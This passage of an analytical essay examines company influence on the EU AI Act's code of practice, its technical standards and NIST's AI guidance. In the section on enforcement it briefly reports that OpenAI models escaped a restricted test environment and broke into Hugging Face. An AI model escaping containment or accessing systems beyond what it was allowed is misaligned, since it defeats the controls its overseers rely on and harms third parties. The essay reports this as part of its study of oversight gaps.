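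Their best evidence is that model providers had more access than other participants. The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations, and fifteen US companies made up almost half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to those workshops, and sources said the Office never gave them the minutes, despite a commitment to do so. In the large meetings, participants submitted questions in advance on an online platform and voted on them, and the Office usually took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said they could respond only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the March draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

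Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission denied the companies had more access than others. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops, which providers attended "in addition to their Plenary participation". Google complained of the opposite in a private meeting in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the head count, but a company that can question a chair directly in a room of thirty has more influence per person than a charity that competes with hundreds of others for ten questions.

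Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was milder, calling the arrangement a possible compromise because the Act did not oblige the Office to include civil society at all. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the openness of the process but said its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

The lack of published minutes matters more than the workshops, because experts on the other side can't contradict claims they never hear. Keeping the meetings private but publishing minutes would have preserved most of the benefit of talking frankly to engineers and let others respond to what the engineers said.

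The evidence that companies influenced the code's text is weaker. It shows that companies asked for certain changes and that the chairs later made them, but not that the chairs made them because the companies asked. The identical wording of the Google and Microsoft papers proves only that the two shared a text, perhaps one that a trade association supplied. The groups chose their examples and did not count the requests that the chairs rejected. They also published before the code was final.

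One of their examples looks mistaken. They write that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model turned into "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output. But the December draft contained both a ban on such uses in the company's terms of use and a separate duty to make "best efforts" to stop the model reproducing protected works. The "reasonable efforts" wording from March seems to come from that duty. The final text contains both a ban in the terms of use and a duty to build safeguards against infringing output.

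### The complaint about the consultants

The campaigners also found that the three organisations supporting the Office had ties to the companies whose rules they were helping to prepare. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and named it a "Partner of the Year" in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

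The groups planned to file a complaint on 4 June 2025 with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They relied on the Commission's tender, which excluded bidders whose conflicting interests might harm the work. Keating reports in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman had already faulted the Commission for not adequately considering conflicts of interest when it hired the investment firm BlackRock for a study on banking rules.

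Wavestone told the groups that it could not describe its tasks because of its customers' privacy. Intellera, CEPS and the Commission had not replied before the investigation was published. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, thought that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission had wide discretion. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether anyone had checked.

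It is unclear what became of the complaint. In the spring of 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described her three open inquiries on AI, and none concerned the consultants (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). Nobody has shown that a consultant slanted a summary, but slanting would be hard to detect without comparing the summaries with the submissions. That is a good reason to give the job to someone with no clients in the industry.

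### The power not to sign

Companies also had a source of influence that the expert in Crawford and Sobel's model lacks, because they could refuse to sign the code. A voluntary code that the leading developers rejected would have embarrassed the Commission, and those involved knew it. One civil society participant told the campaigners that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

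Meta used this threat openly when its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Its lobbying paper on the December draft called the text "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat" to innovation. Google also cast doubt on its participation. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The Commission had by then made cutting red tape one of its main aims, which helped the critics. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the code as facing "a challenging political situation".

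Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claimed that in the last weeks of drafting the Commission gave leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the newest text. This is an opinion article, but Nemitz was a principal adviser at the Commission until he retired that year. They thought the Commission had more power than it was using, because it could give the code "general validity" across the EU by a formal act, without any company's signature, and the Act would still bind any company that refused.

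Critics on the other side walked out or threatened to. Reporters Without Borders left after the March draft. Its director, Thibaut Bruttin, said the code lacked "a single concrete provision" against AI's dangers to reliable information, according to Eunews. The group's departure had much less effect than Meta's would have, because no one needed its signature. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them.

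Meta refused to sign the final version and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, said that MEPs had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

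Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence against strong capture, since a company would be unlikely to reject a text it had written for itself. But a company may also refuse for political reasons, and Nemitz and Oueslati suspected that US firms were signalling support for their government. The other companies' signatures don't settle much either, since they may find the code tolerable because it is sensible or because it asks for little beyond what they already do.

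### Approval of the whole and the energy clause

On 1 August 2025, the Commission published an opinion that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, also found it adequate.

The clause on energy consumption soon tested how much control this approval gave. The Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The December draft followed the Act closely, allowing a provider that did not know the figure to base it on the computing power it had used. The final code excuses providers in certain circumstances when energy data are missing. In October 2025 the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violated the Act's binding text and made the transparency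 duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

He had first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the law. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho opened an inquiry, case 3162/2025, on 19 February 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* lists her questions: how the Commission answered the point about energy, why it thought it could not assess single elements of the code, and how it would decide whether to give the code general validity. She asked for a meeting by 20 March. The case was still open when *The Brussels Times* described her work that spring.

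If the Commission is right about its powers, limited delegation has a gap here. The statute sets the bounds, but the Commission, which should enforce them on the drafters, can only approve or reject the whole code. It won't reject a long code over one line about electricity, so anyone who gets a small exemption into the final text can expect it to survive. The remedy is slow, since the AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, and signatories don't have to accept the update.

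### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 26 in August 2025, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The list includes most of the leading American developers and Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta is still not on it, nor are the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code. The companies that have to answer the questions the drafters left vague will presumably discuss many of them there.

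The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply. Days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

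The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, and that it asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. So the Office now uses the code to assess all providers, as the FAQ had suggested it would.

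It is unclear whether the Office can check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The law's limits were already visible in July, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* finding that it was unclear how the Act applied to the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

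### The code on AI-generated content

A later code covers a different part of the Act, Article 50, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, although providers whose systems were already on sale had until 2 December to add the marks.

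The AI Office organised the drafting much as before, with a public call for participants and independent chairs and vice-chairs. This time there were two working groups, one for providers' technical marking and one for the labels that users of the systems must add. News organisations, broadcasters and other businesses that use AI therefore had a group concerned with their own duties, whereas the first code addressed only model providers.

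The first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI. That is over eight times as many as the earlier code has, but the comparison makes the later process look better than it should. Far more organisations have duties under Article 50, and marking an image costs much less than assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Companies' knowledge is more visible in the code on marking. OpenAI says it uses Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file, and SynthID, a watermark that Google developed. Officials who rely on such tools depend on their makers for the technology, but an outsider with the right detector can test whether a mark is present and whether it survives cropping. Outsiders have no similar way to test a company's claim that a model is "sufficiently safe". The marking code therefore gives companies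 less room than the other code to benefit from a mistaken or self-serving claim, regardless of how the Office arranged the meetings.

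## The European technical standards behind the AI Act

Company employees help to write the EU's technical standards, whereas they can only comment on a code of practice. The standards matter for high-risk AI systems, which take up most of the AI Act. These are used in areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and the courts, where a fault can injure people or violate their rights. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the systems accurate enough. The Act gives little detail on how much providers must do to meet each requirement, and the European Commission has asked two private organisations to supply that detail.

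### From the request to the Official Journal

The AI Act follows an approach the EU has used to regulate products since 1985. For toys or medical devices, for example, legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The two bodies working on AI are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

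| Step | Who takes part | Who settles the text | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after consulting groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment | The Commission | CEN and CENELEC |
| Drafting | Experts whom national bodies appoint, plus observers | A working group, by consensus | Experts who keep up a serious objection |
| Enquiry and vote | Anyone, by commenting through a national body | National bodies, by vote | National bodies |
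| Review | Commission officials | Nobody, since officials assess the text but don't edit it | The Commission |
| After citation | The European Parliament and member states, by formal objection | The Commission, which can restrict the citation | The Commission, by withdrawing the citation |

The Commission made its request in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the final text. The Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory's January 2025 investigation, *Bias baked in*, reports that the EU thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant in ETSI.

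CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It has more than 200 experts and five working groups. The first group advises on strategy. The second drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, the third those on data and bias, the fourth those on human oversight and accuracy, and the fifth the cybersecurity standard. Working-group members speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. A group reaches consensus when nobody sustains an objection on an important point, even if not everyone agrees, and its convenor judges when that has happened.

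When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment, called the Enquiry, and vote on it. Normally the working group then deals with the comments and the national bodies vote again on the final text.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials had registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. It said they attend meetings, explain the law to the experts and warn them of problems early, but have no vote and do not draft the standards.

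The Commission's power lies in its review of the standards. It has hired consultants from Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but that firm also has people on JTC 21, and the Commission decided to rely on its own staff for AI. In February 2025 about a dozen officials did a trial review of every draft then in progress. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the Act's requirements.

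If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and providers who follow it get the presumption of conformity. As with the code, they can comply another way, but then they must prove it themselves. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the first citation under the AI Act came in October 2026. It was for EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company needs to keep its systems within the law.

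In one respect, the Commission has more control over standards than over codes of practice. It says it can only accept or reject a code as a whole, which is how the exemption on energy data survived. But it can cite part of a standard, so it can leave out a bad clause without rejecting the rest.

### Why "acceptable" is not an engineering term

The Act requires that the risk remaining after a provider takes precautions be "acceptable", and that a system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Engineers can measure risk and accuracy, but those measurements don't determine how much risk is acceptable or what accuracy is appropriate.

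Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to look for fraud in 10,000 claims, 200 of which are fraudulent. At an aggressive setting, the system catches 180 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 490 honest people. At a cautious setting, it catches 120 and wrongly flags 98. An engineer can measure all four numbers, but they don't show whether catching 60 more fraudulent claims justifies wrongly flagging 392 more honest people.

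The choice of measure also matters. The system classifies 94.9% of claims correctly at the aggressive setting and 98.2% at the cautious one, but a system that never flags anybody would score 98%. These totals also don't show who is wrongly accused. If most of those people belong to one ethnic group, the system may be unlawful at either setting. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that biased algorithms have led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people in countries including the Netherlands, the UK and Australia.

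A committee can make the value choice itself by setting a limit, such as a maximum rate of false accusations. Or it can leave the choice to the provider by prescribing a process in which the provider picks a limit, writes down the reasons and checks the result. Standards bodies tend to prefer to prescribe a process. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the campaigners that this "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said a company may carry out every prescribed step to detect bias "and then the harm may still be there".

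The checklist that the Commission uses to review standards has two criteria that conflict. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and it should avoid interpreting the law. A committee that puts a number on "acceptable" is interpreting the law, but omitting the number leaves the provider plenty of room for arbitrary choices.

The difficulty is new for the standards bodies. The legal scholars Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom the campaigners cite, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys.

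In Crawford and Sobel's model, the engineer knows the right answer and the regulator doesn't, so she puts up with his bias to get his knowledge. But he knows no more than she does about how many false accusations are acceptable, so if she relies on him for that, she takes on his bias without gaining any knowledge.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people described as members, by themselves or others, and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

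The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives a different figure. The Commission holds no official statistics, but it cites a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. A few months before the survey, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

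Both figures could be true of the same committee. In the campaigners' sample, 65 people (45%) worked for neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry share would have exceeded 50%. A self-employed consultant is independent in a sense, but she may have a technology company as a client, and she doesn't have to declare it publicly.

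Neither method is very good. LinkedIn misses people who don't advertise their committee work, and the survey presumably counts only those who answered. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The campaigners published their numbers and method, so their count deserves more weight, although it is older.

The count also shows that "industry" includes many companies besides the big AI developers. More than half of the company representatives were European, and most European firms, in fields such as medical devices and telecoms, had only one person there. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. Together they made up at least 15 people, about a tenth of the sample. A maker of medical scanners may also want light rules, but it has no particular reason to want the same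 ones as Microsoft.

Attendance is a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work, but for "people who actually write the standards, it is maximum five". Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it as the first draft.

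The EU funds four organisations that can challenge large companies in standard-setting, where they have a legal right to take part but no vote. According to the Commission, its average annual grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. These grants cover work on all kinds of standards, not only AI.

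The funding does give these organisations a presence in the committee. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group. Small Business Standards is convenor of the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, probably the most important post in the committee after the chair. ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work. But the Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process still hinder these organisations, and an expert from a non-profit told the campaigners that it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

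### The votes behind the vote

The national standards bodies cast the votes, and each decides its position in a national committee that mirrors JTC 21. A company with offices in several countries can pay the membership fee and join the committee in each, which small firms and charities can rarely do.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee has agreed, but someone with the time to do that job usually has a lot of influence on the position too.

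An expert with long experience of AI standards described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and say much the same thing, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". In Krishna and Morgan's model of two advisers, a second adviser who leans the same way as the first adds nothing. In a standards meeting, the repetition may also do harm, because a convenor listening for consensus could easily mistake it for wide agreement.

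Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, together with the Irish standards body, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Kwak thinks this kind of contact shifts an official's outlook without any payment or pressure, though nobody has shown that the hosting changed a vote.

Much of this account rests on anonymous interviews by an organisation that campaigns against lobbying. The account establishes that large companies have more ways to take part in the process than anyone else. A dispute over one standard makes it easier to judge what they gained from this.

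### The pull of the international committee

ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. At the time of the investigation, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and the convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. Sources who knew both committees said that JTC 21 was more diverse than SC 42, which consisted almost entirely of big technology companies.

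Europe has agreed to give priority to international standards if they meet its legal and market needs, because a company that sells in fifty countries would rather follow one standard than two. In 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted from IEC. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones.

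The dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. The Microsoft employee who had edited it also became JTC 21's editor for the subject. An expert who sat on both committees said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act's quality management requirement.

In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, so a company can weigh harm to people against its own opportunities and profit. In the AI Act, it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standard also covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. JTC 21 eventually agreed to start a new standard, going through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and departing from it where necessary. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable.

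The result was EN 18286, the standard that the Commission cited in October 2026. The companies therefore lost on the main point, even though one of their own people drafted the text. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that the small-business convenor's working group approved the draft unanimously, so the companies in the group must have found it tolerable in the end. But the quarrel had delayed the start of work on the standard by more than a year. The SC 42 expert also said that nobody there had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law, which suggests that other texts may have adopted it without anyone noticing.

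International work still contributed directly to the European standards after that. In November 2025, ISO was leading the projects on logging and on testing the robustness of neural networks. The four funded organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and none of the contributors to the ETUC newsletter could get to its October 2025 meeting in Sydney.

### The case for leaving it to practitioners

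The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the result. If the strict conflict-of-interest rules that bind the Commission's own expert groups applied to JTC 21, providers of AI systems could not take part.

CEN and CENELEC add that consensus makes a standard good. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes JTC 21 as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a critic of the arrangement, concedes that a law setting out every technical detail would be even more complicated.

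A better argument than any of these is that a committee of practitioners contains rivals. If one company claims that a test is impossible, it has to convince engineers from other companies, who may already be running it. The AI Office had no such check when a provider made the same claim to the code's chairs in a closed workshop. The check works for facts that several companies know, but fails where all of them would gain from the same omission, such as leaving out a limit on false accusations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this failure is likely to be important for AI systems that act on their own, and that industry's part in standard-setting could dilute the constraints on them.

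Giorgi would leave technical details to the standards bodies and keep decisions about fundamental rights out of private hands. That seems right in principle, but it is hard to apply when, as in the welfare example, the same threshold is both a technical detail and a decision about rights.

### Skipping the second vote

Reaching consensus is slow, and the Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, before the duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. By the autumn of 2025 several drafts were badly late, and the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC intervened. They first froze any new AI project unrelated to the Commission's request. Then, in mid-October, they told JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the final vote if the Enquiry vote was positive.

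Leaders of several of the committee's AI standards projects asked to restore the consensus process and said that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that the working groups would get each draft for final comments before it went to Enquiry. The chair of JTC 21 drew up a plan to take account of the concerns.

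When a draft skips the final vote, the experts will address comments from the Enquiry in the next version of the standard. This less noticed part of the decision affects outsiders more, because the Enquiry is the only stage at which people who aren't on a committee can comment on the text. A disability charity that spots a flaw would have to wait for the second edition to get it fixed, and until then providers would have the presumption of conformity under the first.

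In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to an amendment that postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A main reason was that the standards were not ready.

This gives companies that dislike the duties an incentive to delay the standards, which is easy to do in a process that runs on consensus. The postponement has shown that late standards can push back the duties. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected that big companies were delaying JTC 21 on purpose, to keep the work at ISO. They offered no proof, and the difficulty of the subject could explain much of the delay.

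### The power to write the rules itself

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver inadequate standards. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standards.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use this power. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards deficient.

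The Commission can easily reject a weak standard from the committee if it can write a decent specification to replace it within a year, and the experts know that. If it can't, rejecting the standard leaves providers with no agreed way to comply and probably brings calls for another postponement. A dozen officials were enough to review the drafts, but writing them would take far more people, with recent experience of building AI systems, and most of those people work for the companies. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, describe the same dilemma, in which the EU has strong reasons to delegate detailed rules to private bodies but the rules are too political for it to give up control of them.

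### Part of the law, drafted in private

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice changed the legal status of harmonised standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish dispute over crushed rock for a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because it has legal effects, even though a private body writes it. It also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

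Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of some harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused because standards bodies own the copyright and sell the texts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

Corporate Europe Observatory thought the same principle should make the drafting more open. In May 2025 it asked the Commission to disclose who employed JTC 21's experts and to release the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. In July, before the Commission had answered, the organisation complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission answered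 the May request in late August, saying it did not hold the documents.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions. She found it hard to reconcile the Court's rulings with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

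In its reply, the Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but rejected the demand for openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that releasing those documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

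The legal argument is plausible, but it has the odd effect of giving the public a right to read the text only when they can no longer influence it. The reasons for secrecy also apply to some documents much more than others. Draft text has commercial value for organisations that sell standards, but a list of committee members' employers has hardly any, and a few national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees. The Commission says it doesn't hold the documents, but its officials attend the meetings, and five officials in the AI Office unit can log in to the committee's folders.

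Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work, but said that transparency was still unresolved. She noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

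The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewing the substance, and working to involve more of civil society. She also made non-binding suggestions on transparency and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

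On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the proposal's aims as faster standard-setting and better representation of smaller companies. Parliament and the member states could amend it to require the standards bodies to publish who employs each expert. This would cost the bodies very little and settle the argument about who is on JTC 21.

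## NIST and its work with AI companies

In the United States, civil servants at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write the closest equivalent of the European standards. NIST is a measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce that also publishes guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity. It can't fine anyone, and companies are free to ignore its guidance on AI. Company engineers don't vote on the text, but they can influence it through written comments, research partnerships and tests of their own models.

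### How voluntary guidance becomes an obligation

Lawmakers, government buyers and judges turn NIST's guidance into duties. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a company a defence in court if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or with another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered similar protection to companies that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both laws refer to the latest version, so NIST changes the terms of the defence when it edits its guidance, without a vote by legislators.

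Government buyers write NIST guidance into contracts. The Department of Defense requires contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to follow a NIST security publication. NIST has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI models during procurement. In a negligence case, a judge may accept a published guideline as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what a careful company would have done.

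So a company with no duty to follow a NIST document today still has good reason to argue about its wording.

### Comments on the Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST asked for information that July, published a concept paper in December and two full drafts in 2022, and held three public workshops. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments. NIST's staff decided what to change and didn't need the commenters' agreement.

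The final version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework came out in January 2023. It groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. The European standards have the same gap. Companies presumably like this, but it is hard to blame them for it, because NIST has no authority to set limits and was writing for every kind of organisation, from banks to hospitals.

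Politicians have more direct control over the framework's text than any commenter. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### One draft and its comments

In July 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up the previous November, published a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft advised developers of the most capable models on how to estimate the risk that someone would use a model to attack computer networks or build a weapon, and how to manage that risk before release.

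Commenters had different concerns. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) gave the views of a trade association of nearly 400 information companies. Makers of open models, which anyone can download, had a lot at stake because some of the recommended safeguards, such as monitoring use and cutting off abusers, are impossible once a model is on other people's computers. Researchers at Stanford University asked for stronger guidance on reproducible tests and outside testers. The think tank IAPS (2024) had told NIST, in reply to an earlier request, that outside testers needed enough access, independence, expertise and resources.

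The second draft, in January 2025, had more detail on how to test models and on cyber and biological risks, which partly gave the Stanford group what it wanted. NIST also gave more attention to open models, to the responsibilities of other companies in the supply chain, such as those that host a model, and to marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

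If 4 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 5 in 100 can do it with the model, the marginal risk is 1 in 100, a much smaller number for a developer to worry about than 5 in 100. But the change to measuring marginal risk is weak evidence of industry influence, because academics wanted it too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had argued for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), months before the first draft. Marginal risk is also the right quantity if the question is whether releasing the model makes the world more dangerous.

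The difficulty is choosing the comparison. If the novices without the model have no search engine either, perhaps only 1 in 100 will succeed, and the same model seems to add 4 successes in 100. If the participants are trained biologists, who mostly succeed anyway, the model may seem to add almost nothing. Legislators are unlikely to specify the comparison, and a company that runs its own trial can choose whichever one it prefers.

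NIST is now writing guidance on how to evaluate "uplift", the help a model gives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a new draft by 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The 2024 document seems not to have been finalised, as the centre's list of publications includes the second draft but no final version.

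### The consortium

The open comment process leaves a public record of what each company asked for, but the consortium that the Commerce Department announced in February 2024 leaves much less of one. It began with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as universities and non-profits. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside party share staff, data and equipment. Members joined working groups on subjects such as evaluating what models can do and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

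Members advise NIST, whose staff write the guidance. But the law on these agreements bars the government from disclosing a partner's confidential business information, and it allows NIST to withhold some results of joint work for up to five years. If an engineer tells a working group that a test is impractical, outsiders may never learn that this is why a draft omits it.

NIST's consortium is better than the workshops in which AI providers met the drafters of the EU's code without other participants. Its members include academics and non-profits, who can contradict industry engineers if they know enough and have time to attend.

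The government also decides what the consortium works on. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Members could accept the new terms or leave.

### Testing agreements

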